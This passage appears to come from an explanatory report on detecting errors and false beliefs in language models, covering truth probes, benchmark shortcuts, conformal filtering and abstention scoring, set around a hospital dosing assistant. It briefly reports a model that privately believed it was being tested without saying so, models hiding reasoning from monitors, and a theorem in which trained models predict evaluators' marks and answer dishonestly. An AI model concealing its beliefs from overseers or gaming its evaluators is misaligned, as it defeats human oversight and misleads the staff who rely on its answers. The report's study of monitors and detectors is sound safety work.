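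Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simplest statements. In all four model families tested, scores fell as the text became less like the models' training data, which the researchers measured by the probability each model assigned to the text. Translation lowered scores more than its small effect on this measure would predict. Probes declined about as fast on questions that Llama answered correctly as on the full set, so a correct answer to a cleanly worded question doesn't show that the model represents the fact robustly. Larger size didn't prevent the decline either, since the steepest drop with one kind of probe was in Llama 70B, the largest model.

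Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. That may go too far, because heavy typos can also remove information from a statement. In a statistical task that Garg used, the best possible score is known. When the data became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 (where 1 is perfect prediction), but the best possible score fell too, and the probe's share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%. Haller and colleagues don't have a best possible score for misspelled statements, and they didn't test natural paraphrases. Still, a hospital has to use the notes its staff write, so the fall in the probe's score matters there whatever the cause.

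### When a direction counts as a belief

A probe that works on new topics, sycophantic answers and messy notes still may not detect what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation should meet to some degree to count as a belief.

The first is accuracy, which means the representation should mostly match the facts in areas where the model is competent. Truth probes easily meet this standard on simple statements, partly because researchers train them on labels based on the facts.

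Coherence requires beliefs to fit together logically. A model that assigns 90% probability to "the dose is 5 mg" should assign 10% to its negation. Contrast-consistent search builds this condition into its loss, so coherence on the training pairs adds little evidence. The early failures on negated statements suggest that some supervised probes were not coherent.

Uniformity requires the representation to work the same way across subjects and situations. The joint probe from Ying and colleagues comes closest, since a single direction separated true from false on every set they used. Role-play is a harder case. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing people whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods,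 especially when the probes had to separate right and wrong answers given in the same role. It is debatable whether a model in such a role believes the facts, the character's claims, or neither.

Finally, the model should use the representation, so that changing it changes the output. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by adding a truth direction to the activations and measuring how the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one changed. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes. If so, a general probe could still be useful for monitoring, but there would be less reason to expect it to keep working after an update, because the model doesn't use what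 the probe detects.

Another problem is that researchers label the training statements by whether they are true, because nobody has a list of the model's beliefs. The label matches the model's belief for "Paris is the capital of France", but not for "the starting dose is 50 mg" if the dosing assistant has wrongly learned that dose. A probe that read this belief correctly would be marked wrong, and training would push its weights away from that reading.

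### What the impossibility result assumes

Developers wouldn't need to read a model's beliefs from its activations if they could train it to report them. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee this, under specific definitions and assumptions. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable, given what it has observed. They assume that the model and its developers describe the world using the same variables, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. Both assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. They also assume an ideally capable model, which earns the highest expected reward however conditions change.

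The theorem covers cases where the evaluators, such as pharmacists marking the assistant's answers, make no mistakes during training but would make some outside it. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any one of the ideally capable models that earn equal rewards, so it may produce a model that predicts the pharmacists' marks instead of one that answers honestly.

This last assumption is the most open to challenge, because real training may favour simpler solutions or ones closer to what the model has already learned. It isn't known whether that would make training more likely to produce the honest model or the other one.

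A stronger companion theorem shows that if the pharmacists make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every ideally capable model will predict the pharmacists' answers instead of being honest, because honesty would lose reward whenever the pattern applied. An answer key that consistently gives last year's dose for one drug has this effect. However, Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments a capable enough model with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding correct answers is at least consistent with honesty.

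Probes use activations as well as behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that such methods might supply better feedback. But the people who label a probe's training statements have the same limits as the pharmacists. When they label a statement correctly, "true" and "what a labeller would mark as true" coincide, so a probe fitted to those labels could track either. Adding more easy statements would not remove this aliasing.

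### A perfect belief reader and sincere errors

Even if someone solved all these problems and built a device that read a model's beliefs perfectly, it would flag only answers that differed from those beliefs. If the dosing assistant believed that the starting dose was 50 mg and said so, the device would flag nothing.

How much that matters depends on how many errors are sincere. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and honest, 90 are sincere mistakes and 10 contradict its beliefs. The device catches all ten dishonest answers and raises no false alarms. Of the 990 answers it passes, 90 are wrong, an error rate of 9.1%, compared with 10% without the device. As a detector of errors, it has an AUROC of 0.55, because it gives the sincere mistakes the same score as the right answers.

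If 90 of the 100 errors were dishonest instead, only 10 of the remaining 910 answers would be wrong, or about 1.1%. Belief readers are therefore most useful where models have reasons to misreport, such as commercial instructions or pressure from a senior doctor. When a model has learned a fact wrongly, the nurse needs an outside source. A probe trained directly to predict errors might also catch some of these mistakes, but it is a different tool and needs its own tests.

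### Monitors in use

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic developed for reading activations without deciding in advance what to look for. One copy of a model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so it is important that the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

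Monitors of this kind would be more valuable if models' written reasoning became less informative, and there are signs that this is happening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The detector that held up best in Cooney's tests depends on written reasoning.

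There is still little evidence that activation monitors could replace it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood". Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but according to Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

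## Whether published error detectors work under controlled tests

Researchers have published many detectors that use token probabilities, repeated answers or activations to flag hallucinations, and often report high AUROCs. A hospital choosing a detector for its dosing assistant needs to know whether it would score as well on that assistant's answers. When several groups reran published detectors under stricter conditions, many scores fell to near chance, though probes trained on labelled answers often did better.

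### How a useless detector can score well

To evaluate a detector, researchers label a set of answers right or wrong and calculate the AUROC of its suspicion scores. If the detector needs training, they fit it on part of the set and test it on the rest.

Any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones will raise a detector's AUROC. Suppose a hospital copies 100 short right answers, such as "5 mg", from its drug list and has a chatbot write 100 wrong ones in full sentences. A program that counts words would have an AUROC of about 1.0, but it would be useless on the ward, where the assistant writes right and wrong answers in the same style. Testing on held-out answers wouldn't expose the problem, because those answers would have the same difference in length.

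### PARALLAX

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) checked six public test sets for shortcuts that let a detector score well without learning anything about the model's errors. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B and a few of them on 11 other open models. In four of the test sets, the prompt contained both a right answer and a wrong one, so a detector could rely on differences between the two texts.

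As a control, the researchers used a program that has no access to the model and only measures how similarly two answers are worded. The table compares its AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B with those of three of the detectors. SAPLMA is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, DRIFT is the researchers' own probe of how activations change between layers, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether ten further samples contradict the answer.

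| Test set | Answers in prompt | Text similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Legal cases | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth (retrieved documents) | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
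| HaluBench (mixed questions) | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

DRIFT's score on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The new answers also contain different errors, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Still, a hospital would use the detector on freely written answers, so 0.62 is the more relevant figure.

Many detectors scored close to chance on HaluEval even when given the answers. Both probes scored between 0.48 and 0.57 on the medical and legal sets, although another table in the paper lists 0.89 for DRIFT on the medical set.

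The most favorable results were on HaluBench. SAPLMA and DRIFT, which both train on labelled examples, scored about 0.91 there and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. On TruthfulQA, they came close to their best performance with only 250 labelled answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the methods that need no labels as near chance on HaluBench, though their results table shows several at 0.62 to 0.68, still below the 0.77 for text similarity. The two probes therefore beat text alone by about 0.14, much less than their margin over guessing.

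HaluBench is also weaker evidence than it appears. Its labels came from an automated judge, so a probe may have learned to predict the judge's decisions, including its mistakes. The tested models also may not have written the answers. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes HaluBench as a set of existing answers that a model only reads. In PARALLAX, the highest HaluBench score, 0.97, came from a method that the researchers say works only when the answer is supplied. If the models only read the answers, the 0.91 score measures how well a probe can spot someone else's errors, which may be easier or harder than spotting the model's own.

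On RAGTruth, where human experts labelled answers based on retrieved documents, the researchers report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Even in a test on all 500 examples, a detector that guessed at random would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 19 cases out of 20, so a best score of 0.57 from about 20 methods is little evidence of a real signal. However, the results table also lists one method at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The 0.78 comes from a probe based on how much activations vary between samples. It is far outside the range expected by chance, and the paper doesn't explain why its text omits it.

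The published formula for the text-similarity control also doesn't match its reported result. It compares the wrong answer with the right one, so both get the same score. On TruthfulQA, which has one right and one wrong answer to each question, this would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the researchers must have calculated something else to get 0.69. These inconsistencies make PARALLAX's exact figures unreliable, but the large drop on HaluEval doesn't depend on the control and is reason enough to distrust high scores from tests that supply the answers.

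### Answer length and faulty labels

Labels can also favour a useless detector. Many studies label an answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares with the reference answer, in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of longest shared sequence / (words in answer + words in reference)

A common rule counts an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. The score is twice the number of words in the sequence shared with the reference, divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. Suppose the reference is "5 mg" and the dosing assistant answers, "The usual starting dose for an adult with normal kidney function is 5 mg". The answer has 14 words and shares two with the reference, so it scores 4/16, or 0.25, and is wrongly rejected. If the assistant answers "50 mg", it shares one word and scores 2/4, or 0.5, so the rule counts a tenfold overdose as correct.

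Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had people check 200 answers from a Mistral model. About 60% of the answers that ROUGE had labelled wrong were right. The rate across all answers is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many cases where ROUGE disagreed with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The judge model agreed with people much more often than ROUGE did.

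The researchers then used the judge's labels to rescore published detectors. For Mistral on one set of real search queries, the AUROC of perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own tokens were, fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. But for a Llama model, the average scores of both methods rose slightly, so bad labels don't inflate every result.

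Long answers tend to get low ROUGE scores, so a detector that responds to length can score well against ROUGE labels. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the repetition added no information.

Length also predicted errors under the better labels, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. On these questions, semantic entropy predicted errors only slightly better than length did. A hospital that told its assistant to answer in one line would also lose most of the signal from length.

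### Recognising the task instead of the error

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found another shortcut in RAGTruth. The dataset combines answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data. In the test set for Llama 2 7B, 82% of the texts written from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about 35% of the answers to questions and 34% of the summaries.

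The researchers tried a rule that flags every answer to the structured-data task and nothing else. With equal numbers of answers from each task, it caught 54% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. Its AUROC was therefore (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) / 2, or 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that measures how much a model relies on the supplied document, scored 0.73 to 0.75, and SAPLMA scored 0.70.

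The version of ReDeEP that scored 0.73 overall scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. Much of its overall score may have come from detecting which task a prompt belonged to. Simple probes can detect the task, since one identified the structured-data prompts perfectly from the model's activations.

The simple probes gave some information about errors within each task, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69, but this didn't carry over to other data. Every detector that Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall when tested on another question set, SQuAD.

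A hospital could create the same shortcut by pooling data from its wards. If the assistant makes many more errors on newborns than on adults, a detector that recognises newborn cases will have a good AUROC even if it can't separate wrong newborn doses from correct ones. Reporting a separate AUROC for each group fixes this.

### Misleading associations

Even with good labels and a balanced test, some errors are hard to detect because they come from applying a pattern that is usually correct. Suppose most drugs with a certain name ending have a starting dose of 50 mg, but one starts at 5 mg. A model that has learned this pattern may confidently answer 50 mg for that drug too.

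In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied spurious correlations by inventing biographies of 20,000 people and training small models on half of them. They varied the probability that a person's surname determined facts such as birthplace, then tested detectors on the models' answers. Some detectors worked well when surnames didn't predict the facts, but most failed when the probability reached 90%. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and larger models of up to a billion parameters did no better.

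The researchers used SimpleQA to look for the same pattern in real models. They roughly measured association by taking the Wikipedia articles that mention the question's subject or the model's answer and calculating the share that mention both. GPT-5 and three other models became more confident and more consistent as this share rose. That alone could be harmless, because associated answers are often right. But on the two smaller models where the researchers could test a full range of detectors, most detectors were barely better than chance for the most strongly associated answers.

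In an extreme case of the same problem, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a probe on the variation between samples had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, because the model's activations varied less when it repeated a popular myth than when it answered correctly. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.73 on misconceptions, but the reversed score would fail on errors that come from guessing. A hospital's questions are likely to produce both kinds of error.

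### More favourable results

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 sets of tasks. Each model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them against reference answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Stated confidence | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.62–0.68 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.74–0.81 |
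| Using retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 0.60–0.68 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Summarising | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Writing code | 0.54–0.61 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Choosing software tools | 0.50–0.69 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.86–0.93 |

These scores support PARALLAX's conclusion that probes trained on labelled answers are among the best detectors, but they contradict its result on RAGTruth, where SAPLMA scored only 0.46. The two studies used different answers and labels. The mix of tasks may also matter, since PARALLAX describes its RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, which would exclude the structured-data task and its shortcut. Li and colleagues had no baseline that used only the task or the answer's length, so it is unclear how much of the 0.70 to 0.78 reflects error detection. Another detector, MIND, reached 0.84 on one model, which would be harder to explain by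 the task alone.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tests probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing, so a nurse could be warned about a fake drug trial citation before finishing the paragraph. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted for long text, scored 0.71. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, though they had not been trained on any.

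A Claude model with web search supplied the labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, this labeller caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct details. If those rates applied to the main test and the mistakes were random, even a perfect detector would score at most about 0.82. The probe scored 0.90, which suggests either that the labels were better in the main test or that the probe learned to reproduce some of the labeller's mistakes. The labels could have been better because a model's own inventions may be easier to catch than planted errors. But the researchers also counted a detail as invented if the search found too little information about it, so the probe may partly be detecting obscure names, including real ones.

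Computer code avoids some of these labelling problems because researchers can run it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge whether each was correct. The researchers tested whether detectors trained on programs in one language still worked in another.

When tested on the language it was trained on, a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.86 for gpt-oss. In a new language, these scores fell to 0.79 and 0.69. A simpler predictor, which needs no training, is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when judging the program. Its AUROC stayed near 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss. In a new language, the probe was not significantly better than this predictor for either model.

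Predicting whether the model's own judgment was right proved harder. The AUROC of Qwen3-Coder's probe fell from 0.70 on competition problems to 0.48, just below chance, on practical programming tasks. A more specialised probe, which uses only the part of the activations that controls the judgment, held up well when the language changed, falling from 0.76 to 0.73. It had no such advantage on gpt-oss, and it also fell below chance on the practical tasks.

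The remaining signal was mostly about the problem rather than the particular program. Campos and colleagues had each model write up to ten programs per problem. When they compared right programs only with wrong ones for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did as well as one given both the problem and the program, at 0.89. A detector like this could help a hospital decide which requests to send to a pharmacist, but it would be little help in choosing between two answers to the same request.

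### Checks before a score counts

A hospital should first compare any detector with two text-only baselines, which are simple classifiers that use nothing from inside the model. One is given the question, the answer and the answer's length, and the other is given only the question. If the detector is no better than these, the hospital has no reason to pay for it, though a baseline that works on real requests may itself be worth using.

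The test should use answers that the assistant wrote freely in response to real or realistic requests. The labels should come from the hospital's drug list or from pharmacists. If another model labels the answers, people need to check a sample of its labels.

A detector must also work in domains it wasn't trained on, and it can fail even when both the training and test questions are medical. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested detectors for a medical model, BioMistral 7B, on several sets of medical questions. A detector trained on artificially generated questions about research abstracts scored 0.95 on that set, but 0.50 and 0.47 on two sets of exam questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detectors that read individual neurons, and recommended collecting new labels and retraining for each domain.

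Some detectors transfer between datasets. *FlashAttention with Statistics* found that two methods based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, transferred between the six sources in HaluBench. Methods that used one source to choose parts of the model did not. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The higher scores need to be compared with a text-only detector's, because errors in HaluEval can often be identified from wording alone.

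The choice of measure can make detectors seem to transfer between subjects better or worse than they do. *HalluScan* (2026) applied detectors' cutoffs from one subject to another and measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. Scores reached 0.82 to 0.85 on subjects with many errors but only 0.06 on common-sense questions. This gap mostly reflects how common errors were. They made up 93% of the science answers and 2.5% of the common-sense ones, so flagging every answer would score 0.96 on science and 0.05 on common sense.

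Finally, the test has to use the deployed model. *CHORD* (2026) trained three published detectors on each of three models of similar size, then applied them directly to the activations of the other two. The detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but dropped to near chance on the others. Obeso and colleagues got better results by keeping each probe on its original model and having that model read the other models' answers. A hospital that replaced Llama with Qwen in its dosing assistant would therefore have to train a new probe or keep Llama running to read Qwen's answers, and retest either arrangement before relying on it.

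## Deciding what to do with a warning

Suppose a hospital finds a detector that passes those checks. The detector gives each of the dosing assistant's answers a suspicion score. The hospital then has to decide, based on the score, whether the system should show the answer, withhold it, search for more evidence or send the question to a pharmacist. The best choice depends on how common errors are and on the downsides of each action, neither of which AUROC measures.

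### Thirteen checks for each error

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers and 100 are wrong. With the cutoff the hospital has chosen, the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 | 7.5% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 | 0.22% |
| All answers | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

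More than nine in ten alarms are false, because right answers are so much more common than wrong ones. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers flagged and f the share of right answers flagged, then

P(wrong | flagged) = s × e / (s × e + f × (1 − e))

If 10% of the assistant's answers were wrong instead of 1%, 47% of the answers the same detector flagged would be wrong, but so would 2.4% of the answers it didn't flag.

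A nurse who sees a warning should therefore not assume that the dose is wrong. Blocking every flagged answer would withhold 990 right doses to stop 80 wrong ones. The warnings are still useful for deciding what to check, because pharmacists find about one error in every 13 flagged answers, compared with one in every 100 answers checked at random.

Whether this is worth the work depends on how much harm an error does compared with the cost of a check. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when

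P(wrong) × harm of an error > cost of a check

Checking a flagged answer is worthwhile if the harm from an error would be at least 13 times the cost of the check. For an unflagged answer, the harm has to be about 450 times the cost. If the harm falls between these figures, the hospital should check only the flagged answers. If it is below both, even the flagged answers aren't worth checking. If it is above both, as it could easily be for a tenfold overdose, the pharmacists should check everything, and the detector affects only the order of their checks.

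The hospital can also change the cutoff. Suppose a lower cutoff catches 95 errors but flags 40% of the correct answers. The pharmacists then make 2,985 more checks to find 15 more errors, or about 200 checks for each. The lower cutoff is worthwhile only if the harm from one error outweighs the burden of 200 checks, even though the average across all flagged answers is only 43 checks per error.

### Answering only some of the questions

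In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains or passes the question on. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

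The assistant that stated 60%, 80% or 90% confidence in its 100 answers has three points on its curve.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 22% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 14% |

This curve is poor because withholding half the answers removes only about a third of the risk. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a much better one. The model was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts, but on only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about. A reviewer who checked only the least confident fifth of the answers would see about 64 of the 89 errors.

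The most confident 35% of answers, 427 in total, contained no errors, but the true error rate for such answers could still be above zero. If it were 0.7%, a set of 427 answers would contain no errors about one time in 20.

The same confidence score can work well on one set of questions and poorly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model: the average of its token log-probabilities, and a score obtained by asking the model to verify its own answer. On science questions, self-verification raised the share the model could answer at a 10% error rate from 1% to 46%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40% when the model answered 80% of the questions, and the sum of the log-probabilities did better.

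Developers can also train a model to have a good risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used the area under the curve as the reward. In a simulated medical deployment, this was the only training method tested that met the target accuracy while answering a reasonable share of questions. However, the area summarises the whole curve, so a model can have a good area but answer very few questions when the permitted error rate is low. The questions it declines will also tend to be the hard ones. A hospital might get answers about most adults but almost none about newborns, for whom its staff need more help.

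### Filtering claims to meet a target

Conformal methods choose the cutoff so that errors stay below a target rate, without assuming anything about how the model works. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this approach to remove doubtful claims from longer answers, such as a page on a drug's side effects. A hospital could set the target so that at least 80% of its pages contain no false claims.

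1. Collect a calibration set of realistic questions, have the assistant answer them, split the answers into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, write down the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none. Deleting every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
4. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. This is the cutoff.
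5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cutoff, and join up the rest.

Suppose nine calibration answers give the numbers 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth number, 0.7. A tenth answer's number is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth number. When it is no higher, the filter removes every false claim.

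Stricter targets need more data. A 99% target requires at least 99 labelled answers, and with exactly 99, the cutoff is the highest score in the set. A single false claim with high confidence could then make the filter delete nearly everything.

When Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from 30% to 80%, and the share of correct maths solutions rose from 75% to 95%. The filtered answers kept most of their claims.

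### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average, so it may not hold for each patient or client. It assumes exchangeable cases, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to arrive in any order. If one case in ten is a newborn, a filter could meet a 90% target by succeeding on 95% of adult cases and 45% of newborn cases. Calibrating separately on newborns would guarantee a success rate for them, but still only on average.

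The probability is also an average over the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected. With 50 labelled answers and a 90% target, a particular hospital's success rate is typically about four percentage points above or below the target. A claim counts as true if the people who labelled it judged it true, and they may have used an outdated drug list.

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose the filter deletes everything in 60 answers out of 100, and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim. The filter has met its 90% target, but a nurse who receives a non-empty answer has a 25% chance of reading a false claim.

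In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the conformal filter on biographies, maths problems and search questions. When the target was strict, many answers became empty or uninformative. The guarantee also failed when its assumption did not hold. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from a small Qwen model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths.

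They then replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration set restored the target rate, but the filter then deleted many more entire answers. A hospital would also have to guess how common such falsehoods will be.

For multiple-choice questions, conformal methods return a set of options that should include the right one at the target rate. A change in settings can break this guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested this in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* on eight small models, changing only the temperature and the numerical precision, which operators often adjust to save memory.

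On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the sets for one deployment setting contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same setting. When calibration used other settings, the figure averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

For example, a change in temperature can cause this. Suppose the set includes every option with a probability above 10%, and a model gives two options 85% and 15%. Halving the temperature changes these to 97% and 3%, so the second option drops out of the set. The effect varied a lot between models and test sets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead.

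Doula and Mühlhäuser also describe a remedy, which is to calibrate separately for each setting and use the most cautious cutoff. This restores the guarantee for every setting on the list but tends to give longer sets of options. It does not restore the guarantee for settings nobody thought to include.

### Why models guess

A model can avoid some of these errors itself by declining to answer when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests discourage this, because they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance.

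The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before answering. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% threshold, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

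Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another gets 60 right and 5 wrong and declines 35. Ordinary grading puts the first model ahead 70 to 60. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the first scores −20 and the second 45.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these penalties to the main benchmarks, because a few specialised hallucination tests won't change much if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4, which corresponds to an 80% threshold, but leaves the threshold out of the instructions to measure how commercial document-search products behave as sold.

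The penalty argument explains incentives convincingly, but a single penalty treats a harmless mistake and a fatal one alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty also won't stop a model that is 95% confident in the wrong dose from answering, because its confidence exceeds all of these thresholds.

Good calibration does not guarantee sensible abstention either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions they had little or no way of answering, such as questions about invented people or about values missing from a supplied document. Models that abstained more often were not reliably better calibrated on the questions they answered, though 14 models are too few to rule out a connection.

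### Current results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a public ranking of AI models that penalizes wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, built it from 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. Net scores range from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. A model therefore raises its expected score by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, which is a low threshold for recommending a drug dose.

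When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy.

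The page also ranks models by hallucination rate, which has an unusual definition:

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

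A buyer could easily misread the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It doesn't answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, although only about 13% of its right-or-wrong answers are wrong. A cautious model that got 20% right, got 4% wrong and declined the rest would have a hallucination rate of only 5%, but 17% of the answers it gave would be wrong. The cautious model is better at declining when it doesn't know, but a nurse who has already received an answer would be safer with Claude Fable 5.2.

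Abstention now also has some influence on general rankings. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model intelligence, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

### How people use displayed confidence

Showing a nurse the assistant's confidence helps only if the nurse uses it well. A study described by UC Irvine (2025) found that people tend to overestimate language models' accuracy, and that wording that expresses uncertainty helps them judge it better. In two experiments on AI-assisted search, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that people relied too much on wrong information from the model, but colour-coded highlighting helped them detect errors and make better decisions.

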